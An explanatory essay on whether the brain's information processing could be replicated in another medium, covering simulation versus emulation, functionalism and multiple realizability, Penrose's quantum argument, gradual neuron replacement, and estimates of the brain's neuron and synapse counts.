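# Can the brain's information processing be replicated in another medium, and why does the scale of its connections matter?

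## What replicating the brain's information processing would mean

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion junctions through which one neuron influences another. Together they turn sensory input and the effects of past experience into movement, speech and thought. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have argued since the 1940s over whether a different physical medium, or substrate, such as a silicon chip, could carry out the same processing. They disagree partly because some facts about the brain are still unknown, and partly because "same" is ambiguous. A machine could match a brain in what it does, in how it does it, or in what, if anything, it experiences.

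A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites, and sends its own signal, a spike, down a thin fibre called the axon. A spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. In the 1920s, Edgar Adrian recorded from single sensory nerve fibres and found that the pulses are discrete and that their frequency reflects the strength of the stimulus, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) recount in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field. A synapse is the junction between one neuron and the next. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. When neuroscientists count a brain's connections, they usually count synapses. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and all the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*,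 which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

The idea that such a network performs calculations dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch. Their unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, according to the summary in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it performs OR. Nothing in that description is specific to living tissue, and in 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a small learning network out of vacuum tubes and motorised potentiometers.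 John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, compared neurons with the electronic components of the day in speed, size and energy use. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the comparison from neurons to minds, proposing that mental states resemble the states of a computing machine, an early form of functionalism.

### When a physical system computes

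A program can model a river or a planet's orbit, but that does not mean the river or the planet computes anything. If a brain's activity is computation, a machine that performs the same computation does the same thing as the brain, just as two calculators both add. If a brain does something else, even a perfect computer model may only describe it.

Putnam offered one of the first accounts of what it means for a physical system to compute. On his account, a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the states in a computational description, so that the physical changes mirror the computational steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that such matches are too easy to find. For example, suppose a rock warms through four temperatures in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second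 and fourth 1, the rock has "computed" the sequence 0101, just like a circuit that keeps flipping its own output.

Later accounts add conditions. On a causal account, each physical state has to bring about the next one. The rock fails this condition because the sun causes it to warm, and a rock at the same temperature may cool in the evening instead. On the mechanistic account, a computing system is an organised mechanism whose function is to transform its internal states by a rule, and the rule refers only to differences among those states, not to what they are made of. Gears, relays and transistors can all follow the rule for addition if the medium offers enough distinguishable states and the parts are organised in the right way. Such a process is medium-independent, as is chess. Digestion is not, because it has to break down actual food. Much of the philosophical argument about brains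 concerns whether their processing is more like chess or more like digestion.

Whether computing involves processing information depends on what "information" means. In one sense, a signal carries information when it reliably correlates with the state of its source. The firing rate in Adrian's nerve fibres carries information about the strength of a stimulus in this sense, whether or not we call the nerve a computer. A calculator can compute without processing this kind of information, because its digits need not correlate with anything outside it.

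### Behaviour, process and experience

Two devices can reach the same answer by different steps. A person can add 47 and 38 on an abacus or a pocket calculator and get 85 either way. On the abacus, each rod stands for a decimal place. The user adds 8 to the 7 in the units, leaves 5 there and carries 1 to the tens, which is the only carry in the sum. A calculator that works in binary holds the two numbers as 101111 and 100110, in patterns of high and low voltage. Its adding circuit makes four carries to reach 1010101, which the calculator converts to 85 for the display.

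How much the steps differ depends on how detailed the description is. Both devices add place by place and carry the excess, but a list of each carry would be different for each device. A third machine with the calculator's binary circuit, but with electromechanical relays instead of transistors, would make the same carries as the calculator. Those two machines would differ only in a description detailed enough to include the switches.

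A replica of a brain could likewise match the original's behaviour, giving the same outputs for the same inputs, without matching its inner process. Zanichelli and colleagues grade the match in behaviour by how complex the behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality the model captures, whether the match holds in situations unlike those in the data, and whether the model learns over seconds, days or years. To match the inner process, a replica would have to go through corresponding steps at some stated level of detail. To match the experience, it would have to see red or feel pain as the original does. The abacus and the calculator don't illustrate this kind of match, since hardly anyone supposes that either has experiences.

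Sandberg and Bostrom rank these possible achievements. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database of the brain, none of which is an emulation yet. The next is a model that shows basic activity of the right kind, such as slow-wave sleep, followed by one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and then one that resembles a particular brain more than it resembles any other. Subjective experience appears only near the top, alongside the ability to fill a person's social role and the question of whether the emulation would be the same person. They hold that no strong metaphysical assumption is needed for a model to get as far as the social role. For subjective experience, however, they assume multiple realizability, the claim that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. They say it is not obvious how the top levels relate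 to the lower ones, and they leave the top levels unexamined.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science. Software that lets a new computer run programs written for an old one reproduces what the old processor and memory did with the stored bits, and ignores the electronics underneath. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f, depending on the input I and the current state, and let a function g read the output O off the state:

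x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and readout G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states also turns the first system's rule f into F. This condition excludes a system that gives the right outputs only because of a clever readout G.

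Requiring a replica to produce exactly the same outputs as the original would probably exclude any model of a brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. Such a replica would say things the person could have said, but it would not predict what the person will actually say.

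They add that copying the brain does not require full understanding of it. The builders would need the components and the local rules by which one state leads to the next, but would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is arranged as it is.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary is a narrow output of a brain, and many different inner states could have produced the same pages. The argument is strong for diaries, but a model with much richer data might generalise far better. It would still be a simulation if its inner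 steps were not the brain's.

Other sources use the terms more loosely. Schons, who co-wrote the report, argues in the companion essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that large language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's, and compares them with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscles. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, likens current AI to glass crystal and an emulation to a lab-grown diamond. The diamond comparison omits the difficulty that an emulation on chips would share a brain's organisation but not its material, whereas a lab-grown diamond is carbon, exactly like a mined one.

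To fix the point at which a model deserves the stronger name, the report introduces the term "minimal brain emulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website version of the report, require that such a model:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- respect an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
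- use at least point neurons, which have no spatial extent and simply sum their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- operate at the timescale of spikes.

The website defines a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The full-length document of September 2025 requires at least 90% of the neurons and has no condition on volume.

A model that meets the list's requirements may still be a poor candidate, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain is measured separately. The list also omits plasticity, the lasting change in synapses through which brains learn, and the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, so a model whose synapses never change could qualify. Schons sets more requirements in the companion essay, including certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes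 with activity, and finds no existing model that meets them all.

### The level of detail

All these definitions leave open how detailed the match has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from high-level computational modules down to quantum interactions. Four of these levels show the range.

| Level | What the model tracks | Items in a human brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimate them |
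|---|---|---|
| Whole regions | Areas of the brain and the links between them | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ links |
| Point neurons | Each neuron as one unit, and each synapse | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ synapses |
| Neurons with branches | Voltages and ion currents in small segments of each cell | 10¹⁵ segments, about 10 variables in each |
| Molecules | The type, position and velocity of every molecule | 10²⁵ molecules |

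Whether a model counts as a replica depends on the level of detail chosen. A model of whole regions may reproduce how activity spreads across the brain, but it has no individual neurons, so it cannot replicate processes that depend on them. A point-neuron model includes every cell and synapse but leaves out dendrites, the branches of a neuron, so it omits any computation that happens in these branches. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, characterise the state of the brain's network by properties such as ion concentrations, receptor density and the pattern of phosphate groups on its proteins, none of which a simple point neuron represents. One researcher can therefore call a model an emulation and another call it a simulation without either being wrong about the model.

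The amount of computation needed also depends on the level of detail. Each finer level adds variables, and the computer often has to update them more frequently. For a single neuron, the simplest spiking model takes about 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion channels in the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200. Sandberg and Bostrom take these figures from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. They estimate that simulating a whole human brain in real time would take 10¹⁸ operations per second if each neuron is treated as a point, 10²² if the model includes the neurons' branches, and 10⁴³ if it includes molecules.

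Whether a brain emulation can use a model coarser than individual molecules depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that small-scale details can vary without changing what happens on the larger scale. In a computer, the exact electric currents can vary a little without changing any bits, so a programmer can predict the machine's behaviour from the bits alone. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, and a forecast that leaves out the smallest motions fails. There is some reason to worry about brains, since stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. That finding is evidence against models that average over large groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether anything inside the neuron must be modelled in similar detail. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no scale above the atoms were separable in this way.

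In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, most of the experts expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of small molecules inside each segment of the cell. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level as an open empirical question. To help answer it, Sandberg and Bostrom propose building the most detailed model possible of some small system, then removing one kind of detail at a time to see when the activity starts to go wrong.

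## The argument that cognition does not depend on its material

Most defences of substrate independence, the claim that cognition depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, combine four premises:

1. A mental state is what it is because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states.
2. Physically different systems can have the same pattern of causes and effects.
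3. A machine without living cells, such as a digital computer, can follow the pattern in a human brain closely enough to do what the brain does.
4. Whether a machine follows that pattern is a fact about the machine, whatever anyone chooses to say about it.

If all four premises are true, a suitable machine could perceive, remember, reason and control behaviour as a person does. Premise 1 is more controversial when applied to feeling pain than to remembering a telephone number, so the argument is stronger for cognition than for experience.

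### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Premise 1 is functionalism. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads a creature to believe it is hurt, want relief and nurse the wound. Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) made this more exact with the probabilistic automaton, a set of states and a table of rules. For each combination of current state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and movement. For example, a system in state A that receives a damage signal might have a 0.9 probability of moving to state B and pulling back a limb. Only the table defines A and B, so they could be states of neurons, transistors or something else.

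Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. To be capable of pain, a creature would need something like a ranking of preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. It would also have to rank those signals very low among its preferences.

Putnam's opponents were the identity theorists, who held that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. He argued that, if they were right, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain would all have to share that state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Because identity theorists made the same claim about every mental state, a single counterexample would refute them. Hunger would be one if mammals and octopuses both feel it but have different brain states when they do. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. He had no measurements of octopus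 brains to prove it, and he admitted that evolution can produce nearly the same structure twice, as he believed it had with the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from minds to whole sciences. One of his examples was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but it may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered all such exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or". Fodor expected physical descriptions of psychological categories to be disjunctive too. He added that if any automaton shares an organism's psychology, vast numbers of different ones probably could, since equivalent automata can be made "out of practically anything". This claim bears most directly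 on copying a brain, but he supported its premise, that some automaton shares an organism's psychology, only by citing the general progress of computer simulation.

The main objection to these arguments is that they use a looser standard for comparing minds than for comparing brains. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) examined how neuroscientists distinguish brain areas, which they do partly by what the areas contribute to behaviour and partly by comparing species. Researchers have learned a great deal about human vision from macaques, which would be surprising if the two species saw by different means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Bechtel and Mundale argued in a 1999 version of the paper that mental and neural kinds match across species if we describe psychology and the brain at the same level of detail.

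*Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. If "memory" means any lasting effect of experience on behaviour, both species have it, but both brains also fit an equally loose description, as networks of neurons that change with experience. A description detailed enough to distinguish the hippocampus from mushroom bodies calls for an equally detailed description of the memories, and a person's memory of a wedding has little in common with a bee's memory of a flower patch.

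Defenders of multiple realizability dispute the diagnosis. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that psychological descriptions run from coarse to fine (vision, colour vision, trichromatic vision) but questions what the matching scale for brains would be. The philosopher Ken Aizawa argues that scientists can usefully compare species that use different mechanisms. Carrie Figdor points to what biologists call degeneracy, in which structurally different elements perform the same function. Brain imaging often shows different areas active when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it.

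Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems have to perform the same function in different ways, and the differences have to contribute to that function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail the test, because both metals pull corks by being rigid. A well-known case involving ferrets also fails. Researchers rewired the animals' developing brains so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see, but much less well than normal ones, and Polger notes that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The rewired cortex was therefore doing a somewhat different job from normal visual cortex, in a somewhat similar way.

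Applying the test takes judgement. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger denied that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are a case of multiple realization, but in their 2016 book they accepted them as one. Shapiro had also argued that when two mechanisms really differ, little will be true of both beyond dull facts, such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Aizawa answers that differences can compensate for one another. In an electric circuit, for example, 10 volts across 5 ohms and 20 volts across 10 ohms both give 2 amperes.

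This debate does little to settle whether a brain could be copied in another material, because all the animal cases involve living neurons, and animals share much of their neural chemistry. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same molecular pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones, which the philosopher John Bickle cites as evidence against multiple realization. Aizawa replies that the proteins in the pathway vary between species. But they are all still proteins, so even widespread multiple realization among animals would be only weak evidence that cognition could run on silicon.

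Polger and Shapiro argue that good evidence for multiple realization is scarce, which is a reason for doubt but does not show that a silicon version of a human capacity is impossible. An identity theorist could even accept such a version. David Lewis suggested that pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, much as temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid. The objection about grain also has less force against a replica than against Putnam's octopus, because the builders of a replica can describe the brain as finely as they like, though they still need to know whether another material can match it at that grain.

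### What a computer can simulate

Arguments for premise 3 often appeal to the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. He also showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other such machine by executing instructions that encode the other's behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is commonly formulated as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). A method is effective if it is a finite set of exact instructions that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

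The Church-Turing thesis does not entail that a computer could simulate any brain. Such simulation requires that, for every physical process in brains, some Turing machine can calculate to any desired accuracy what the process will do. The thesis concerns only methods that a clerk could follow, and a physical process need not follow such a method.

The Church-Turing thesis could be true even if the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process were false. Turing proved that no Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone found a crystal that glowed green for programs that stop and red for programs that don't. The thesis would still be true, since no clerk could reproduce the crystal's answers by following rules, but no Turing machine could simulate the crystal. Jack Copeland says that several well-known philosophers,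 including Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland, confuse the two claims. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci quotes him at length in a 2013 blog post.

The stronger claim may well be true anyway. Computers can solve the standard equations for neurons, such as the Hodgkin-Huxley model, step by step and as precisely as anyone needs, and nobody has found anything like the crystal. This evidence is inductive and could in principle be overturned, but most of physics rests on the same kind of evidence. Whether a simulation would finish in a useful time is a separate, practical question.

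Computability also concerns outputs, not the steps that produce them. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* with two methods of sorting a list, which reach the same result by different steps, as the abacus and the calculator did. So anyone who wants a computer to match the brain's process as well as its outputs has to choose a program that follows the same steps.

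Brains pose a further difficulty because many of their signals are graded. The voltage in a dendrite varies continuously, while a digital computer stores each value to a limited number of digits. If neurons made use of every decimal place, rounding would lose information. But noise limits the precision of any real signal. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a channel with random noise of the standard bell-curve kind can carry at most

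C = ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per sample,

where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. At S = 100, the limit is half of log₂(101), or about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten levels. Even at S = 10,000 it is only about 6.6 bits, or a hundred levels, and an ordinary 16-bit number distinguishes 65,536. Time needs no infinite detail either, because 2B samples a second are enough to reconstruct a signal that contains no frequencies above B.

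Numerical detail finer than the brain's noise would be lost before another cell could use it. Rounding will still make a simulation drift away from the particular brain it copies, but the brain's own noise would also cause drift, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the errors be smaller than that noise. The simulation may also need to include noise with the right statistical properties to behave like the original.

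### Penrose and quantum effects

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 3 because he thinks human thought does something no computer can do. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, we can construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning follows such rules. She could construct the unprovable statement for her own rules and, according to Penrose, see that it is true. But then she would have established something her rules cannot establish, so her reasoning cannot follow them.

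Most critics reject the step in which she sees that the statement is true. The statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and she may have no way to tell whether the rules that govern her own brain are consistent. They would be very complicated, and she has never seen them written down. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, and the theorem does not apply to inconsistent rules.

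Penrose also needs a physical process that computers cannot simulate. Quantum computing would not be enough, since an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though in general extremely slowly. He therefore proposed that some undiscovered, non-computable law governs how quantum superpositions collapse. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the relevant superpositions occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells.

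Such a superposition would have to last long enough to affect what a neuron does. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long it would last. In a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the cell membrane at once. Collisions with nearby molecules and the electrical pull of other ions would in effect record which side the sodium ions were on, destroying the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an excitation moving along a microtubule, Tegmark estimated about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule superposition would vanish at least ten billion times too soon.

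Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from the one Hameroff and Penrose proposed. Using other assumptions about the distance between the superposed states, the charges involved and the surrounding material, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might lengthen this by another factor of a thousand, which would bring it into the range of neural activity. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model, and the thousandfold increase rests on conditions they had not measured in living neurons. A longer-lived superposition would not support the rest of Penrose's theory, because it would not show that neurons use the superposition to compute, let alone to do something non-computable.

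### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another argument for premises 2 and 3 does not use Turing machines. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs and changes with experience by the same rules. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as they would have from the neuron, so they respond in the same way, and so do the rest of the brain and the muscles. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement. After about 86 billion replacements, no neurons remain, and the person still behaves as before.

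If a device responds to every input with the same output as the neuron it replaces, the brain's behaviour will stay the same almost by definition. The harder question is whether such a device can exist. Its inputs and outputs have to include every way a neuron affects the rest of the brain. Besides spikes, these may include chemicals that drift beyond the synapse, electric fields and exchanges with cells that are not neurons. The chemical signals may be especially difficult to reproduce.

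A real device would also be slightly inaccurate, and the kind of error would matter as much as its size. Suppose a neuron receives signals from 10,000 devices, each wrong by one unit. Random, independent errors would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If every device erred in the same direction, the total would be 10,000 units. A flaw that is undetectable after one replacement could therefore change the behaviour of the whole brain after billions of replacements.

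The philosopher David Chalmers has given a well-known version of the argument, which he extends to conscious experience. Piper (2011), in *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False*, objects that Chalmers assumes a silicon chip can have the relevant causal powers of a neuron, which is just what his opponents deny. Piper is criticising the argument about experience, but the argument about behaviour relies on a similar assumption. Engineers could at least test that one in principle, by replacing a neuron with a device and measuring how the neighbouring cells respond.

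Gradual replacement is in one way harder than building a complete replica. A device among living neurons has to release real transmitter molecules, because its neighbours respond to nothing else. In a complete replica, every neighbour is another device, so a number sent down a wire could replace the molecules. If no chip could ever work in a living brain, gradual replacement would be impossible, but a complete replica might still be possible. Arguing for the replica would then require different reasoning, because the argument from gradual replacement would no longer support it.

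Chalmers argues that gradually replacing the parts of a stomach with metal, while preserving the pattern of causes, would eventually end digestion, whereas a brain treated the same way would keep its mental properties. Piper replies that the metal stomach has not preserved the pattern, because metal does not act on food as enzymes do. They disagree about which causes belong in the pattern. Metal cannot preserve the pattern if it includes what enzymes do to starch, but it can if the pattern includes only which part sets off which, though digestion would still stop. Chalmers's case for minds therefore depends on thought being unlike digestion, in that a description of which states lead to which leaves out nothing essential.

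### Whether any object runs any program

Premise 4 would fail if running a program were only a matter of how we describe an object. Putnam's 1967 paper hints at this objection in a passing remark that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description". In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he developed it into an argument against the functionalism he had founded. An ordinary object never returns to exactly the same physical state, so the same kind of labelling that made a warming rock "compute" 0101 would work for the whole sequence of states in any program. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them would match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

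If Putnam and Searle are right, a rock already runs a copy of anyone's brain, and the claim that a computer could do so is true but worthless. Pigliucci points out that the objection would also undermine computer science, since it leaves no difference between a computer and a rock.

The usual reply is that a genuine match between a system and a computation must also cover what the system would have done with other inputs. A unit that outputs 1 when both inputs are on performs AND only if it would have output 0 with either input off. We can label a rock's state this morning "1", but the rock would have been in the same state whatever inputs we had in mind.

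Chalmers found that even this condition is too weak for programs without inputs. A rock with a clock and an adjustable dial attached would satisfy it for every such program, because the clock reliably keeps producing new states to label, and different dial settings can stand for different starting points. He therefore requires that the program's state have separate components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and that the parts influence one another as the program specifies. A network of 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. To match it, an object would need 100 distinct parts that interact correctly from each of those states. Engineers build chips that do this, but there is no reason to expect it of a rock.

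This still allows most objects to perform some simple computation. Pigliucci finds that unsatisfying as an account of minds, but it does not undermine premise 4, which requires only that very few objects perform the same computation as a given brain.

### Medium independence

Another of Piper's worries about computation is that abstract descriptions have no causal powers. A blueprint of a tap, for example, does not supply water. A functionalist can answer that the thinking is done by a physical machine that fits the description, not by the description itself. But then the machine's physical properties may matter, and a defender of substrate independence has to explain why they matter for a tap and not for a mind.

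The usual explanation is medium independence, a property that chess and addition have but digestion lacks. John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985 for formal systems such as chess, which we can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, while Gualtiero Piccinini uses it for physical mechanisms. Medium independence is a stronger condition than multiple realizability. A mousetrap is multiply realizable because engineers can make it from many materials, but it has to act physically on a mouse, so it needs rigid parts or something equally effective. An adding circuit is also medium independent because it operates only on differences between its own states.

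Chess is medium-independent by definition, but showing that a mechanism in the brain is medium-independent takes evidence. Piccinini argues that spikes are medium-independent, and he and Neal Anderson also cite the success of artificial neural networks as models of the visual system. Chirimuuta disagrees in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). A spike usually ends in the release of a chemical at a synapse, and the chemical's effect depends on the shape of particular molecules and how strongly they bind.

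Zoe Drayson replies that this misunderstands the claim. The properties of neural tissue affect how the brain computes, just as the properties of silicon affect how a chip does, but to compute is to implement a formal system, and formal systems are not tied to any particular material. Chirimuuta answers that nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system. Neuroscientists' models leave out physical detail, but that does not make the brain a formal system, just as a storm does not become one when a forecaster's model omits almost everything about it.

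Drayson is right that dependence on chemistry does not by itself refute medium independence, because every computer depends on the properties of its parts. The test, as with the substitute neuron, is whether a different material that preserved the same distinctions would leave the rest of the brain's activity unchanged. Chirimuuta thinks philosophers have focused too much on what is possible in principle. She argues that brains are practically medium-dependent, meaning that no fundamentally different material could feasibly reproduce everything they do.

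## How many connections the brain has and how they are arranged

Whether another material could feasibly do what a brain does depends partly on how many parts a builder would have to copy. The usual totals for a human brain, 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, are estimates that researchers scaled up from samples. The synapse total is much less certain than the neuron total.

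### Counting neurons

Published estimates of the number of neurons in the brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981. Around 1991 they settled on 100 billion, a figure for which *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) found no clear source. The estimates varied partly because some parts of the brain have far more neurons per cubic millimetre than others, so a count in one part is a poor guide to the rest.

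The isotropic fractionator, the method that produced the figure of 86 billion, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a liquid. Researchers dissect the brain into large parts and break up each part in a detergent solution. The detergent destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact, according to *All brains are made of this*, a comparison of 27 species. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in small samples under a microscope, and scale the counts up to the full volume. If a millionth of the liquid contains 500 nuclei, the whole contains about 500 million.

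To separate neurons from other cells, they stain the nuclei for NeuN, a protein found only in neurons and in most types of them. A few types, such as the mitral cells that relay signals about smell, do not produce it. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which uses the same method, treats these types as too rare to affect the totals.

Azevedo and colleagues applied the method in 2009 to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The average was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely points out how little four brains can tell us about people in general. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

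86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion,

where 3.18 is the multiplier for a sample of four. A later study of five women aged 71 to 84 gave an average of 67.3 billion and an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the first. The women's brains were lighter, but among those five brains Goriely saw no clear relation between weight and number of neurons, so weight may not explain the gap.

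Roberto Lent, who worked on both studies, defends the figure in his reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death, but also recommends caution in using such estimates. Even if Goriely is right, the neuron count is uncertain by tens of per cent, whereas published synapse totals differ by a factor of ten.

Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. It has about 69 billion of them, or 80%, in a tenth of the brain's mass, according to the reference database BioNumbers. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 16 billion, or 19%, which leaves about 1 billion for the rest of the brain. Counts for the cortex vary a good deal. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

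The split between the cerebellum and the cortex affects any average taken over the whole brain. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells, which typically have only about four short dendrites for receiving signals, while a neuron in the cortex may receive thousands of connections.

### Counting synapses

Dissolving the tissue would destroy the synapses, so researchers have to count them in place. They cut thin slices from many parts of the cortex, stain them to make the synapses visible, and focus a microscope down through a small box-shaped region of known volume. They count each synapse only at the depth where it first comes into focus, so that they don't count it twice. If regions of 100 cubic micrometres contained 30 synapses on average, there would be 300 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The cortex has roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres of grey matter, the tissue that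 contains its cell bodies and most of its synapses, so the total would be 150 trillion.

In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) sampled the brains of five young men and estimated a similar figure, an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex. The neocortex makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex, but a total for the whole brain must also include the cerebellum and the deeper structures.

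Higher totals often come from multiplying round numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, for instance, amount to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Schons implies a total in between. He considers a simulation with 600 synapses per neuron to have five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, or about 260 trillion to 520 trillion across 86 billion neurons. The full published range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses corresponds to an average of about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

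### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

These totals can be checked against a piece of cortex mapped synapse by synapse. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area underneath. The researchers stained the tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick. They photographed every slice with an electron microscope, then used software to trace the cells from slice to slice and mark the synapses.

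The sample has a volume of 1.05 mm³ and contains 16,087 neurons. The software found 149.9 million synapses. The researchers checked selected axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3% of the software's detections were false. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated 152.8 million synapses in total, two-thirds of them excitatory.

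That is about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying by 500,000 mm³ of cortical grey matter gives 73 trillion synapses, less than half of Tang's total. But the same calculation gives too few neurons, about 8 billion instead of 16 billion. The sample includes some white matter, which consists mostly of long axons and has few synapses. The sample's neuron density is also about a third lower than earlier estimates for human temporal cortex.

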